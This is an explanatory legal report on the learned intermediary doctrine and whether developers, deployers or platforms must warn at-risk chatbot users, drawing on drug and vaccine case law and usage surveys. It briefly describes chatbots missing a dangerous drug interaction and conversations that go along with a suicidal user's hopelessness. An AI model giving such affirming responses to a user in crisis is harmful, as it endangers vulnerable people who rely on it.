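# The learned intermediary doctrine and AI chatbots: who must warn users at risk

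## Product warnings and the path from AI developer to user

Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American product liability law, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the clinician who prescribes the product. For example, the manufacturer of an antidepressant gives doctors information on side effects, including the risk of suicidal thoughts in younger patients. A doctor who knows the patient's history weighs that information and decides whether to prescribe the drug, which the patient cannot lawfully buy without a prescription. A person with depression can also use a chatbot, with no clinician involved. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her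 best friend.

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, a conversational AI system that a company offers for almost any use rather than one approved purpose, and nobody prescribes it. If a chatbot is dangerous for some users, someone has to warn them. It is unsettled whether any person or business between the AI company and the user can do this as a prescribing doctor does for a drug. All sides draw on ordinary product law in their arguments.

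### Negligence, strict liability and kinds of defect

A person injured by a product can usually sue its maker on two theories, negligence and strict product liability. Negligence depends on whether the maker took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict product liability, the maker has to pay if a defect in the product caused the injury, even if it took all reasonable care.

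In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) ties the growth of both theories to new technology. In the nineteenth century an injured person could generally sue only the business that had sold them the product, so a driver hurt by a badly made car could sue the dealer but not the manufacturer. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York decision, removed that barrier for negligence claims. Strict liability came with mass production. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed it in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of the law.

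Courts sort product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect occurs when a unit departs from its intended design, as when a hairline fracture makes one soda bottle explode. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit shares it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the lack of a proper warning made the product defective, or its maker negligent, and caused the injury. Manufacturing defects matter little for chatbots, because a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer is usually running as its developer built it.

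For the other two kinds, the word "strict" is misleading. Sharkey explains that most courts today judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and a warning by whether it was reasonable. Both tests are close to negligence. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, would also require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the product's benefits at lower risk, but few states have adopted this requirement. Strict liability also applies only to products, and it is disputed whether a chatbot is one.

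An example from medicine shows how the two claims differ. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, with verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug. The chatbot reported no interaction, but one component of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The study appeared in 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since, but suppose a patient had relied on the answer, taken both drugs and collapsed. Under a design claim, the developer should have built the chatbot to check such questions against a database of drug interactions or to send the patient to a pharmacist. Under a failure-to-warn claim, the developer should have told the patient that the chatbot can miss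 serious interactions. A good warning does not necessarily defeat the design claim, because many courts will not accept a warning as a substitute for removing a hazard that the company could have removed at reasonable cost.

### What makes a warning adequate

A product maker has a legal duty to warn people about dangers it knows of or should know of. The duty does not cover obvious dangers, so a kitchen knife needs no label saying that it cuts. No single formula determines whether a warning is adequate, and a jury often decides. Courts generally consider whether the warning names the specific danger and conveys how bad it could be, and whether the people at risk are likely to see and understand it. The tone must also fit the harm, so "may cause drowsiness" is inadequate for a drug that can stop a person's breathing. Marketing that plays down a danger can make an otherwise adequate warning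 inadequate.

Many chatbots carry a short notice that the system can make mistakes. That notice warns the verapamil patient that an answer might be wrong, but it does not mention drug interactions or that an error about them could be fatal. It is even less suited to a suicidal user, for whom the danger may come from a long, sympathetic conversation that goes along with the user's hopelessness rather than from a factual error.

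One of two refinements in the Restatement (Third) that bear directly on chatbots concerns products that are safe for most people but dangerous for a few. It grew out of allergy cases. A maker must warn if a substantial number of people are allergic to an ingredient, and the more severe the reaction, the smaller that number can be. This reasoning extends fairly easily to chatbot users in a mental health crisis.

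A seller can also have a duty to warn after the sale. This duty applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people who need the warning and can get it to them in a useful form, and when the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A toaster company often doesn't know who owns its toasters, but a chatbot company can show its users a warning the next time they open the service. Sharkey concludes that AI developers remain responsible for risks that emerge in use, even if they tested the model and filed the paperwork before release.

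### Causation

A plaintiff who shows that a warning was inadequate must also show that a better one would have been heeded and that heeding it would have prevented the harm. In the verapamil example, the patient must show that a clear notice about drug interactions would have sent them to a pharmacist, and that the pharmacist would have caught the problem in time. The claim fails if the patient never reads notices or if the pharmacist would also have missed the interaction.

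Nobody can observe what a person would have done if adequately warned, so some states apply a "heeding presumption" in the plaintiff's favor. The court assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. New Jersey applies this presumption, but California's appellate courts have declined to. The difference could decide a case about a user in crisis, because it is far from clear that an on-screen notice would have led the person to close the window. A design claim avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether a safer design would have prevented the harm, regardless of whether the user would have read a warning.

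Even then, an intervening cause may relieve the defendant of liability. This is something that happens after the defendant's wrongful act and contributes to the injury. If it was foreseeable, the defendant normally remains liable. If it was so unforeseeable or extraordinary that holding the defendant responsible would be unfair, courts call it a superseding cause and the defendant is not liable. The classic example is *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.*, a 1910 Kentucky case in which gasoline leaked from a derailed tank car and a bystander struck a match. The court reasoned that the railroad could still be liable for the explosion if he was careless, but not if he meant to start a fire.

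Courts long treated suicide as a superseding cause, a deliberate act that cut off everyone else's liability. Most now allow exceptions, for example where the defendant's wrong brought on the mental state that led to the death, or where the defendant had a duty to protect the person, as a hospital or jail does. The defense also comes up whenever another party stands between maker and user. If a business licenses a model and switches off the safety filter that came with it, the developer will call that decision a superseding cause. The argument weakens if the developer knew that its customers often did this.

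State judges and legislatures make most of this law, and it varies by state. North Carolina and Virginia, for instance, do not recognize strict product liability in tort, so a plaintiff there must prove negligence or breach of warranty. The same death could therefore support a stronger claim in some states than in others. California's rules are especially important for now because, as OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February, a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding there.

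### Developer, deployer, platform, user

A drug passes from manufacturer to pharmacy to patient, and a prescriber controls the last step. The route from an AI developer to a chatbot user varies more, and it can include a deployer and a platform. The developer is the company that trains the AI model. A deployer is a business that offers the model to users inside its own product or service, such as a startup that sells a wellness app built on another company's model. A platform is a service through which people reach a chatbot made by someone else, such as an app store or a social network. One company can fill several of these roles.

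| How the user reaches the chatbot | Developer | Deployer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a web browser | OpenAI | OpenAI | None |
| ChatGPT app on an iPhone | OpenAI | OpenAI | Apple |
| A startup's wellness app, running on an OpenAI model, on an iPhone | OpenAI | The startup | Apple |
| Another company's chatbot, opened inside ChatGPT | Whoever trained its model | That company | OpenAI |

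The arrangement in the last row is recent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced that outside developers could launch their products directly inside ChatGPT. OpenAI can therefore be the developer and deployer in one conversation and the platform in the next, without the user leaving the app.

None of these rows includes a clinician. A doctor is involved when the AI runs inside a hospital's records system and flags problems for them, and Etkin and Joralemon treat that arrangement as legally distinct from AI that advises patients directly.

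An AI developer can still be responsible when another business builds the final product. Sharkey notes that makers of defective components can be liable alongside the maker of the finished article, and also cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision. A manufacturer had supplied turbines without asbestos, and parts containing asbestos were added later. The Court held that the turbine maker could still owe a warning. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn, or build in safeguards, once it learns that others are retraining its product to make abusive images. That stretches the case somewhat. The Court was applying maritime law, which does not bind state courts on land, and its rule covers products that require the dangerous part, whereas a language model does not require a reckless deployer.

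### How many people are at risk

An at-risk user is someone more likely than most to be harmed by a chatbot's answers, such as a child, a person who is suicidal or delusional, or a patient managing a serious illness. No survey counts the whole group, but several measure parts of it or the larger population it comes from.

The health research organization KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. About a third (32%) had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Use for mental health was higher among adults under 30 (28%) and the uninsured (30%). In a second poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

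Figures on people in crisis come from the industry. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer estimated the two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. By September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the 0.15% rate has held, the first group is now 1.8 million people a week worldwide.

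The 1.8 million estimate is uncertain because the underlying rate is more than a year old and OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially. Rare events are also hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would by itself produce 600,000 of the 1.8 million, while missed cases would make the true figure higher. The estimate also does not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition, since people in despair use every popular service. Still, a developer that has published such a figure will struggle to argue that it could not foresee suicidal users, or that they are too few to warrant a warning.

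The surveys also give some idea of how often another person is involved. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Of all the health users, 18% said that having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for turning to AI, as did 38% of those under 30.

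RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million, had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share (19.8%) had received counseling from a mental health professional. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of the young people who took such advice from a chatbot had told no one about it.

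## How the learned intermediary doctrine works and the case for it

A prescription drug can lawfully reach a patient only through a prescriber, and American courts built the learned intermediary doctrine around the prescriber's position. By contrast, a young person who tells no one about a chatbot's advice has nobody to weigh it with.

### Marcus, Sterling and the Restatement

A New York trial court laid the groundwork for the doctrine in 1948 in *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*, a case about a prescription suppository that carried a risk of overdose. According to Arnold and Duncan's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2014), the plaintiff claimed that the manufacturer should have warned the patient's parents directly.

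The judge found no negligence. In a passage that FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* reprints, the judge noted that the company had made representations to physicians but none to the plaintiff. The judge reasoned that a physician was unlikely to set aside his own knowledge of drugs and let a manufacturer choose the dose, and that a physician who did rely on the manufacturer's information would surely read it before prescribing. The judge conceded that the same allegations would have been sufficient if the company had sold the drug to the public without a prescription.

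*Marcus* favored manufacturers more than the modern rule does. The complaint alleged that the company's information was inadequate, but the judge saw no negligence because doctors could be expected to know their drugs. Later courts still trusted doctors but required manufacturers to inform them properly.

The phrase "learned intermediary" came from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a case that the manufacturer lost in 1966 in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Maxine Cornish had taken Aralen, a chloroquine drug used for arthritis, every day for about four years. It permanently damaged her retinas, a side effect that occurs in a small percentage of patients. According to the opinion in Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*, an online case record, doctors first described the condition in a British journal in October 1959, when she had been taking the drug for nearly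 a year. In 1960, Sterling added the risk to the product card that its sales representatives gave to doctors, but it did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, the month after she stopped taking the drug. A jury awarded her $110,000, later reduced to $80,000, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed.

Sterling had argued that it owed no warning about a reaction confined to a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted that argument for over-the-counter goods, partly because a label warning people with an allergy is useless to someone who does not know they have it. But the Eighth Circuit treated the learned intermediary as a reason to require a warning about a rare danger. A doctor who knows the early symptoms can look for them, so "there is an excellent chance that injury to the patient can be avoided," especially when the damage is slow.

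The modern wording of the doctrine is in section 6(d)(1) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998). It treats a prescription drug or medical device as not reasonably safe if the manufacturer does not give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to prescribers and other health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks ..." Section 6(d)(2) requires a warning to the patient if the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that providers will not be in that position.

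### Which states and products it covers

The doctrine now has support in all fifty states, though that support is firmer in some than in others. Justice Owens of the Washington Supreme Court wrote in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2022) that every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had adopted it "in some iteration." Owens based that count on Eli Lilly's own brief and a 2012 Texas decision.

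Reed Smith, a law firm that writes openly for defense lawyers on this subject, keeps a more detailed tally. Reed Smith's *The Learned Intermediary Rule* counts 37 states where the highest court or a statute has adopted the doctrine. The firm's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* adds that in four states the support comes from an intermediate appellate court. Roughly nine others have weaker authority. The firm's total of fifty includes West Virginia, whose highest court rejected the doctrine in 2007.

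Courts first applied the doctrine to drugs and have since extended it to devices, including pacemakers, catheters and breast implants. Delaware's Supreme Court did so in 1989 in a case about an intrauterine device, Georgia's in 2003 and Arizona's in 2018. The doctrine also covers devices that are not implanted. In 2024, California's Supreme Court applied it to a machine for electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression by inducing a seizure with an electric current.

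Section 6(a) of the Restatement covers only products that a seller may lawfully distribute on a health-care provider's prescription. This excludes a blood pressure cuff from a drugstore shelf and a general-purpose chatbot. Anyone who wants to apply the doctrine to chatbots therefore has to argue by analogy from the reasons behind it.

### A drug case step by step

Suppose a company sells a prescription arthritis drug that, like Aralen, slowly damages the retina in a few patients, and one of them loses much of her sight.

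She must first show that the company knew or should have known of the danger. Justice Groban stated California's version of this requirement in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), the ECT case. For a negligence claim, the patient must prove that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned of it. For a strict liability claim, she must prove that the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific and medical knowledge at the time. The manufacturer need not warn of risks that are speculative, negligible, or already known to the medical community. If nobody could yet have known about the eye damage, her warning claim fails even if the injury is severe.

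The next question is whether the company adequately warned the prescriber, which depends on the warning's form as well as its content. In *Sterling*, the Eighth Circuit accepted that a jury could find that doctors did not regularly consult the product cards and might miss a change in them. Owens notes that federal rules now call for 18 sections of safety information for prescribers, including dosage, adverse reactions and use in pregnancy. A jury may consider whether the company followed those rules but still decides whether the warning was adequate.

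If the company did not adequately warn the doctor, it loses the doctrine's protection and the patient can sue, but not on the ground that the company failed to warn her personally. Michelle Himes, the plaintiff in the California case, argued that a manufacturer that fails to warn the doctor must warn the patient instead. The court rejected this argument, which would have spared her from having to prove that the missing warning to her doctor caused her injury. The duty to warn is still owed to the doctor, and a manufacturer that breaches it has failed in its broader duty of care to the patient.

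An adequately warned doctor must then decide whether the drug suits this patient and how to monitor her eyes. If a reasonably careful doctor would not have prescribed it, or would have ordered eye examinations that this one skipped, the patient has a malpractice claim against the doctor, but the company has met its duty to warn. A company that failed to warn adequately can rarely use the doctor's mistakes as a defense. Sterling blamed Cornish's doctors for failing to keep up with the medical literature, and the Eighth Circuit replied that a manufacturer that negligently fails to warn is liable regardless of what the doctors did.

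Finally, informed consent law requires the doctor to tell the patient about the important risks of the treatment, and the patient decides whether to go ahead. If the doctor knows about the eye damage and says nothing, the patient's claim is against the doctor. In Washington, that claim would be for breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation to put the patient's interests first.

The doctrine determines whom the manufacturer must warn, so it does not resolve every claim about the drug's design. Under section 6(c) of the Restatement, a drug's design is defective if its foreseeable risks are so great, compared with its benefits, that reasonable health-care providers who knew both would not prescribe it for any class of patients. Few drugs would fail that test, because a drug that is wrong for most people passes if it is right for one identifiable group. The test can be this lenient because doctors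 can limit the drug to that group. A chatbot developer would have trouble claiming the same leniency, since nobody limits the chatbot to the users it suits.

### When the doctor would have prescribed anyway

A patient must prove both that the warning was inadequate and that the inadequacy caused the injury. Because the warning goes to the doctor, causation depends on what the doctor would have done with a better one. The Eighth Circuit's remark that a manufacturer is liable whatever the doctors did is therefore too broad if taken alone.

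Manufacturers win most easily when the doctor already knew the risk. In *Odom v. G.D. Searle* (1992), a federal appeals court found no causation because a stronger warning would not have added to what the doctor knew or prompted the doctor to pass the information on. A Florida appellate court ruled similarly in *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Mason* (2009).

*Himes* was a harder case. Michelle Himes had severe depression, and doctors had tried at least nine drugs and hospitalized her several times. One of her doctors, Raymond Fidaleo, then gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She said she had heard only about short-term memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not told her doctor about the risk of permanent amnesia and brain damage. For the purposes of its motion, Somatics assumed that its device could cause those injuries and that its warning was inadequate. It argued that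 she would lose anyway because Fidaleo had testified he would still have recommended the treatment. The federal trial judge agreed. The appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether the right test was what the doctor would have recommended.

The California court unanimously held that a patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that an objectively prudent person in the patient's position would then have declined the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it. Groban reasoned that informed consent would be pointless if only the doctor's decision counted. The doctor's advice remains central, however, because the patient would have heard about the risk from someone who could explain it, compare it with the alternatives and calm unwarranted fears.

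A jury would therefore consider how ill the patient was, whether the treatment was established or experimental, how much good it was likely to do and what other options remained. It may also consider the patient's particular circumstances. The opinion cites an earlier case in which a largely paralyzed man relied on his arms and shoulders for any mobility. Physical therapy was already improving his shoulder, so a jury could conclude that a prudent person in his position would have refused a procedure that might tear it. The court acknowledged that such a refusal may be rare when a doctor recommends a treatment as a last resort to save the patient's life.

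Himes wanted the court to ask what she herself would have done. The court chose the objective test because injured people tend to believe, in hindsight, that they would have refused the treatment. It added that the test is useful when the patient has died or cannot testify.

Defense lawyers disliked the ruling. Boranian (2024) complained that it lowers the plaintiff's burden and will lead to "outright speculation." The objective test does require a jury to imagine a conversation that never took place, but it at least gives the jury circumstances to check. A rule that looks only at the prescription also involves speculation, because it relies on a doctor to say, after the injury, what he would have done with information he never had, and the doctor has reasons to stand by his original decision.

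Other states may decide the same facts differently. In *Salinero v. Johnson & Johnson*, a 2021 device case under Florida law, the federal appeals court required proof that the treating physician would not have used the product. Fidaleo's testimony would have ended Himes's case under that rule. Groban found that decisions from the highest courts of Mississippi, New Jersey and Ohio also supported that rule, although none had expressly considered Himes's argument. Texas and Utah decisions seemed to allow it.

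The court in *Himes* limited its objective test for causation to prescription drugs and devices and took no position on other products. A California judge could therefore still ask what a particular chatbot user would have done after a warning, which is hard to establish if the user has died.

### The defenders' reasons

The Washington Supreme Court made the case for the doctrine in *Dearinger*, in response to the plaintiff's argument that modern medicine had made it obsolete. David Dearinger alleged that he suffered a hemorrhage and a stroke less than two hours after taking Cialis, Eli Lilly's drug for erectile dysfunction, and that the company had not adequately warned users of the risk. He asked the court to require any manufacturer that advertises to patients to warn them directly, and the court refused.

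The court returned to four reasons it gave when it adopted the doctrine in 1978: doctors exercise independent judgment, patients rely mainly on that judgment, doctors decide what to tell their patients, and manufacturers have difficulty communicating with patients directly.

For the first two, the Owens court relied more on legislation than on evidence of how doctors and patients behave. Washington physicians may prescribe only for a legitimate medical purpose and within their scope of practice, and the state can discipline those who do not. It is also illegal to sell, deliver or knowingly possess a prescription drug without a prescription. Patients still have to go through the doctor, whom the court called a gatekeeper, however much an advertisement influences them. Two medical journal articles suggesting that advertising changes what doctors prescribe did not persuade the court. It said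 that if a doctor fails to exercise independent judgment, the remedy is a malpractice suit or professional discipline.

This is a strong answer to complaints about rushed appointments and drug advertising, but it ties the doctrine closely to prescription law. Without those statutes, the court would have needed evidence that people actually consult an expert and rely on what they hear. For chatbots that evidence is mixed. In KFF's March poll, fewer than half of the people who had used AI for mental health followed up with a professional.

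The last of the four reasons has weakened over time. In 1991 the Arkansas Supreme Court described direct warnings to every patient as "virtually impossible in many cases," a passage quoted in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce court filing. By 2022, Eli Lilly did not dispute that it could communicate with consumers, but argued that doctors were better placed to explain the risks. The Washington court agreed on two grounds.

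One reason for the doctrine is that drug information is complex, and a doctor can understand the 18 sections of a prescriber's label better than an average patient can. Another is that a doctor can tailor a warning to the patient's history and needs, while a manufacturer doesn't know that history and can issue only broad warnings. A federal appeals court made a similar point in *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), in an often-quoted passage that described the choice of a drug as a medical judgment based on knowledge of "both the patient and the palliative."

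Justice Gordon McCloud agreed with the result in *Dearinger* but not with the claim about complexity. Manufacturers' warnings may be hard for patients to follow because companies write them for doctors, and the concurrence cited public health websites that explain the same drugs in plain language. This criticism is fair, but it does not answer the argument about tailoring, because even a very clear leaflet cannot be adjusted for each reader's kidney function.

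Defenders also worry that direct warnings could lead patients to refuse treatment they need. A California appellate court reasoned in *Carmichael v. Reitz* (1971) that a patient given all the technical information would have no way to evaluate it and might refuse a drug needed to stay alive. Kentucky's Supreme Court made a similar argument in *Larkin v. Pfizer* (2004), reasoning that a typical warning lists scores of side effects, however unlikely, and that a frightened reader might give up vital treatment. The argument is strongest when the treatment is necessary. Groban observed that people generally use consumer products for convenience or pleasure, while patients often need prescription products for their health. Scaring someone away from a chatbot will usually do less harm than scaring them away from heart medication, though the harm may be greater for a person who cannot get an appointment.

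Courts in many states have also said that the doctrine protects the relationship between doctor and patient, because a manufacturer's warnings could contradict the doctor's advice and undermine the patient's trust. Reed Smith adds the example of off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes a drug for a use that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. In a 2006 study, 21% of prescriptions by office-based physicians were off-label, and more than half of cancer drug use is off-label. FDA rules restrict what manufacturers may say about such uses, so a direct warning might not fit the reason the patient is taking the drug. This argument applies only when there is a doctor-patient relationship to protect, so it doesn't justify withholding a warning from someone who has no doctor.

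### Four conditions for a sound intermediary

Most of these reasons depend on four facts about the prescriber: they control access to the product, have expertise, know the individual patient, and owe that patient a legal duty. No court applies the four together as a formal test. The list is this report's own summary of the case law, and it gives a common standard for comparing a prescriber with a therapist, a business, a parent or an app store.

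The prescription requirement gives doctors control over access to drugs. If a doctor thinks a drug is too dangerous for a patient and refuses to prescribe it, the patient cannot lawfully get it without a prescription from someone else. This is why the Washington court could presume that patients rely on doctors. An adviser whom the user can skip does not have this control, even if the advice is good.

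Expertise allows a doctor to turn a technical warning into a decision. It includes general medical training and knowledge of the particular product. The manufacturer must supply that product knowledge if the risk is not already well known. In *Sterling*, Cornish's doctors had the training but, on the evidence favorable to her, had not received an effective warning about retinal damage.

Knowledge of the individual patient is separate from expertise about drugs, as the cases on pharmacists show. Pharmacists have that expertise and some control over access, but many courts refuse to impose on them a general duty to warn customers about side effects. An Illinois appellate court explained in *Fakhouri v. Taylor* (1993) that choosing a medication requires an individualized judgment, and that the prescribing doctor presumably knows the patient's current condition and medical history. A pharmacist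 who had to give such warnings would step between doctor and patient without that knowledge.

The legal duty makes the intermediary responsible for its own failures. A doctor must prescribe with reasonable care and disclose important risks, and the patient can sue a doctor who fails to do so. Owens relied on this in concluding that the doctrine still leaves patients a remedy. If the intermediary owed the user no duty, a manufacturer could escape liability by warning someone who was free to ignore the warning.

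The difficulty of reaching patients is not on the list because it describes the manufacturer's position, not the intermediary's. It would also give a chatbot developer little support for relying on the doctrine, since the developer can reach its users directly.

Prescribers do not always do what the doctrine assumes. Somatics's lawyer told the California court that Himes's doctor had never read the material the company sent him, and the court left open whether that would defeat her claim. The doctrine still lets a manufacturer rely on doctors in general, because their training, their control over prescriptions and their duties to patients do not depend on which customers the manufacturer chooses. For ordinary goods, where the law does not guarantee these safeguards, the sophisticated intermediary doctrine requires a supplier to show that it actually and reasonably relied on a knowledgeable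 buyer.

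## When courts refuse the doctrine because no real intermediary exists

Under section 6(d)(2) of the Restatement (Third), even a prescription drug manufacturer must warn patients directly if it should know that their clinicians are badly placed to reduce the danger. According to the drafters' commentary, which FindLaw quotes, this covers treatments in which the provider has a "much-diminished role as an evaluator or decision-maker." Their example is a mass vaccination clinic, where the manufacturer must warn patients if a direct warning is feasible and can be effective.

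The drafters left two other situations to the courts, which disagree about both. One involves drugs, such as birth control pills, for which regulators already require information for patients. The other involves drugs that companies advertise to the public.

### Polio vaccine at public clinics

The vaccination rule came from *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (Merrill, 1968), which arose from a polio vaccine clinic held in West Yellowstone, Montana, in March 1963. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the oral vaccine. Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took it and within a month had symptoms of polio, which left him paralyzed from the waist down.

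The vaccine contained live virus and in rare cases could cause the disease. Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had reported a risk of less than one case per million doses, mostly among adults. Wyeth, the manufacturer, printed excerpts from the report on a sheet packed with each 100-dose bottle. The pharmacist did not read the sheet, and Davis never saw it. Davis did see the campaign's posters and testified that its advertising had convinced him it was his civic duty to take part.

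Wyeth argued that it had informed its customer, an Idaho medical society, of the risk and that the society had decided to go ahead. Merrill, writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that a warning to the prescribing doctor is ordinarily enough. But the clinics gave this prescription vaccine "to all comers," and no doctor weighed the risk for each person, so it resembled a drug sold over the counter. Wyeth therefore had to warn the recipients itself or require the medical society to warn them. The society could not accept the risk on their behalf. Wyeth's salesman had managed the campaign, so the company knew nobody was passing on the warning.

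Wyeth also argued that no sensible person would refuse a vaccine over a one-in-a-million risk. The court replied that the choice was less obvious for an adult in Davis's position. The Surgeon General's report had predicted that about 0.9 in a million people over 20 would catch polio naturally in 1962, so the risks with and without the vaccine were about equal. The court held that a manufacturer must warn when the severity and likelihood of the harm, weighed against the benefit, call for a "true choice judgment." It said that posters, a form to read and sign, or a spoken warning would have been enough. Judge Hamlin dissented, noting that Wyeth had told the medical society about the report and that the society ran the program.

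Six years later, in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Wyeth argued that *Davis* should be limited to its facts, and Judge Wisdom rejected the argument. In 1970 a nurse at a county health clinic in Mission, Texas, gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who developed paralytic polio about two weeks later. The nurse had read Wyeth's warning, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. A jury awarded $200,000.

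This time Wyeth had played no part in running the clinic, and said it had not known the clinic would give the vaccine without a doctor's assessment. Wisdom held that the company had reason to know, because a manufacturer must know how its industry distributes its products, and Wyeth's own expert had testified that most people got this vaccine through mass programs or county clinics. Wisdom conceded that the result might have been different if Wyeth had lacked reason to know.

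The court also presumed that Anita's parents would have heeded a warning, unless Wyeth showed otherwise. Some local pediatricians had begun to give infants a killed-virus vaccine first, so a warned parent might have had a safer option. Anita's mother had twice gone back to the clinic for further doses, even after the child fell ill, but the court gave this little weight because nobody had yet told her about the danger.

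A 1985 magazine article, hosted online by the Cato Institute, argued that rulings like *Reyes* threatened public health for the sake of "a few grievously suffering plaintiffs." This objection is serious because a person who refuses a vaccine can endanger others, and a test based on individual choice gives that risk little weight. The objection is weaker against *Davis*, where the Surgeon General's committee had advised against giving this type of vaccine to most adults in mass campaigns. In 1986, Congress set up no-fault compensation for childhood vaccine injuries, which took many such claims out of the ordinary tort system and, according to FindLaw, partly displaced this exception.

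### Birth control pills

A direct warning is harder to justify for patients on the pill, because they have a doctor. Justice Abrams nonetheless argued for one in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), writing for the highest court of Massachusetts.

Carole MacDonald was 26 when her gynecologist prescribed Ortho's birth control pill in 1973. The dispenser carried a warning, required by the FDA, about abnormal blood clotting "which can be fatal." An accompanying booklet added that clots could form in the brain. MacDonald read both, but neither used the word "stroke." She testified that her gynecologist had mentioned only bloating and that she would have refused the pill if she had known it could cause a stroke. In 1976 she had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue.

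The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned the gynecologist but not MacDonald. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, warning the gynecologist was enough, so the trial judge set aside the verdict for MacDonald. The Massachusetts court reinstated it.

Abrams reasoned that a healthy young woman usually takes an active part in choosing the pill over other contraceptives, while the doctor has a "relatively passive role." The doctor typically sees her once a year and renews the prescription for a year. MacDonald's last checkup was eleven months before her stroke. The FDA had found that patients could not be expected to remember everything a doctor told them and needed written information to consult later. Ortho already had to supply that information, so direct warnings were clearly feasible.

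The court also held that complying with FDA rules did not automatically make the warning adequate. Jurors could conclude that "abnormal blood clotting" did not convey the danger to an ordinary reader the way "stroke" would have, or that a warning of death did not prepare her for permanent disability. The FDA later added strokes to the required list of side effects.

Justice O'Connor, dissenting, objected that the record contained no evidence for the majority's assumption that doctors were passive. A Massachusetts doctor had to judge whether the pill suited the patient and disclose its important risks, and could adapt the explanation to her medical history. If MacDonald's gynecologist mentioned only bloating, the usual remedy was a malpractice claim, which MacDonald had not brought.

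Most courts have sided with O'Connor and kept the doctrine for the pill, according to FindLaw. But in 1989 the Eighth Circuit, the court that coined "learned intermediary," required direct warnings for an intrauterine device, partly because doctors generally did not decide patient by patient whether it was suitable. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to nicotine patches in 1997 because the FDA already required warnings to consumers.

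### Drugs advertised to patients

The pill cases also raised the question of whether the doctrine should apply when a manufacturer encourages patients to ask for its product. Casey (1993), in *Laying an Old Doctrine to Rest*, proposed an exception for elective drugs and devices that companies promote to consumers who then decide with little input from a doctor. Casey's main example was breast implants.

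New Jersey adopted an advertising exception six years later. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, Justice O'Hern (1999) considered claims about Norplant, a set of six contraceptive hormone capsules that a clinician places under the skin of the arm. The plaintiffs alleged that Wyeth had advertised Norplant on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. At this early stage of the case, the court had to accept their account as true.

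O'Hern argued that advertising undermines the reasons for the doctrine. A company that urges patients to ask for a drug by name can hardly object that a direct warning would intrude on their relationship with their doctors. It also cannot claim that it has no way to reach patients, because drug companies spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998. By then, patients made their own decisions under informed consent law, and doctors had less time to explain risks. In a 1997 FDA survey of 1,000 patients, only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of the drugs they were taking. O'Hern acknowledged that the complexity of drug information might still be a reason to rely on doctors.

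The exception applies only to manufacturers that advertise to patients. If Wyeth had supplied information only to doctors, the plaintiffs would have had no claim that it should have warned them directly. A company that follows the FDA's rules on advertising and labeling is also presumed to have given an adequate warning, though a plaintiff can rebut that presumption.

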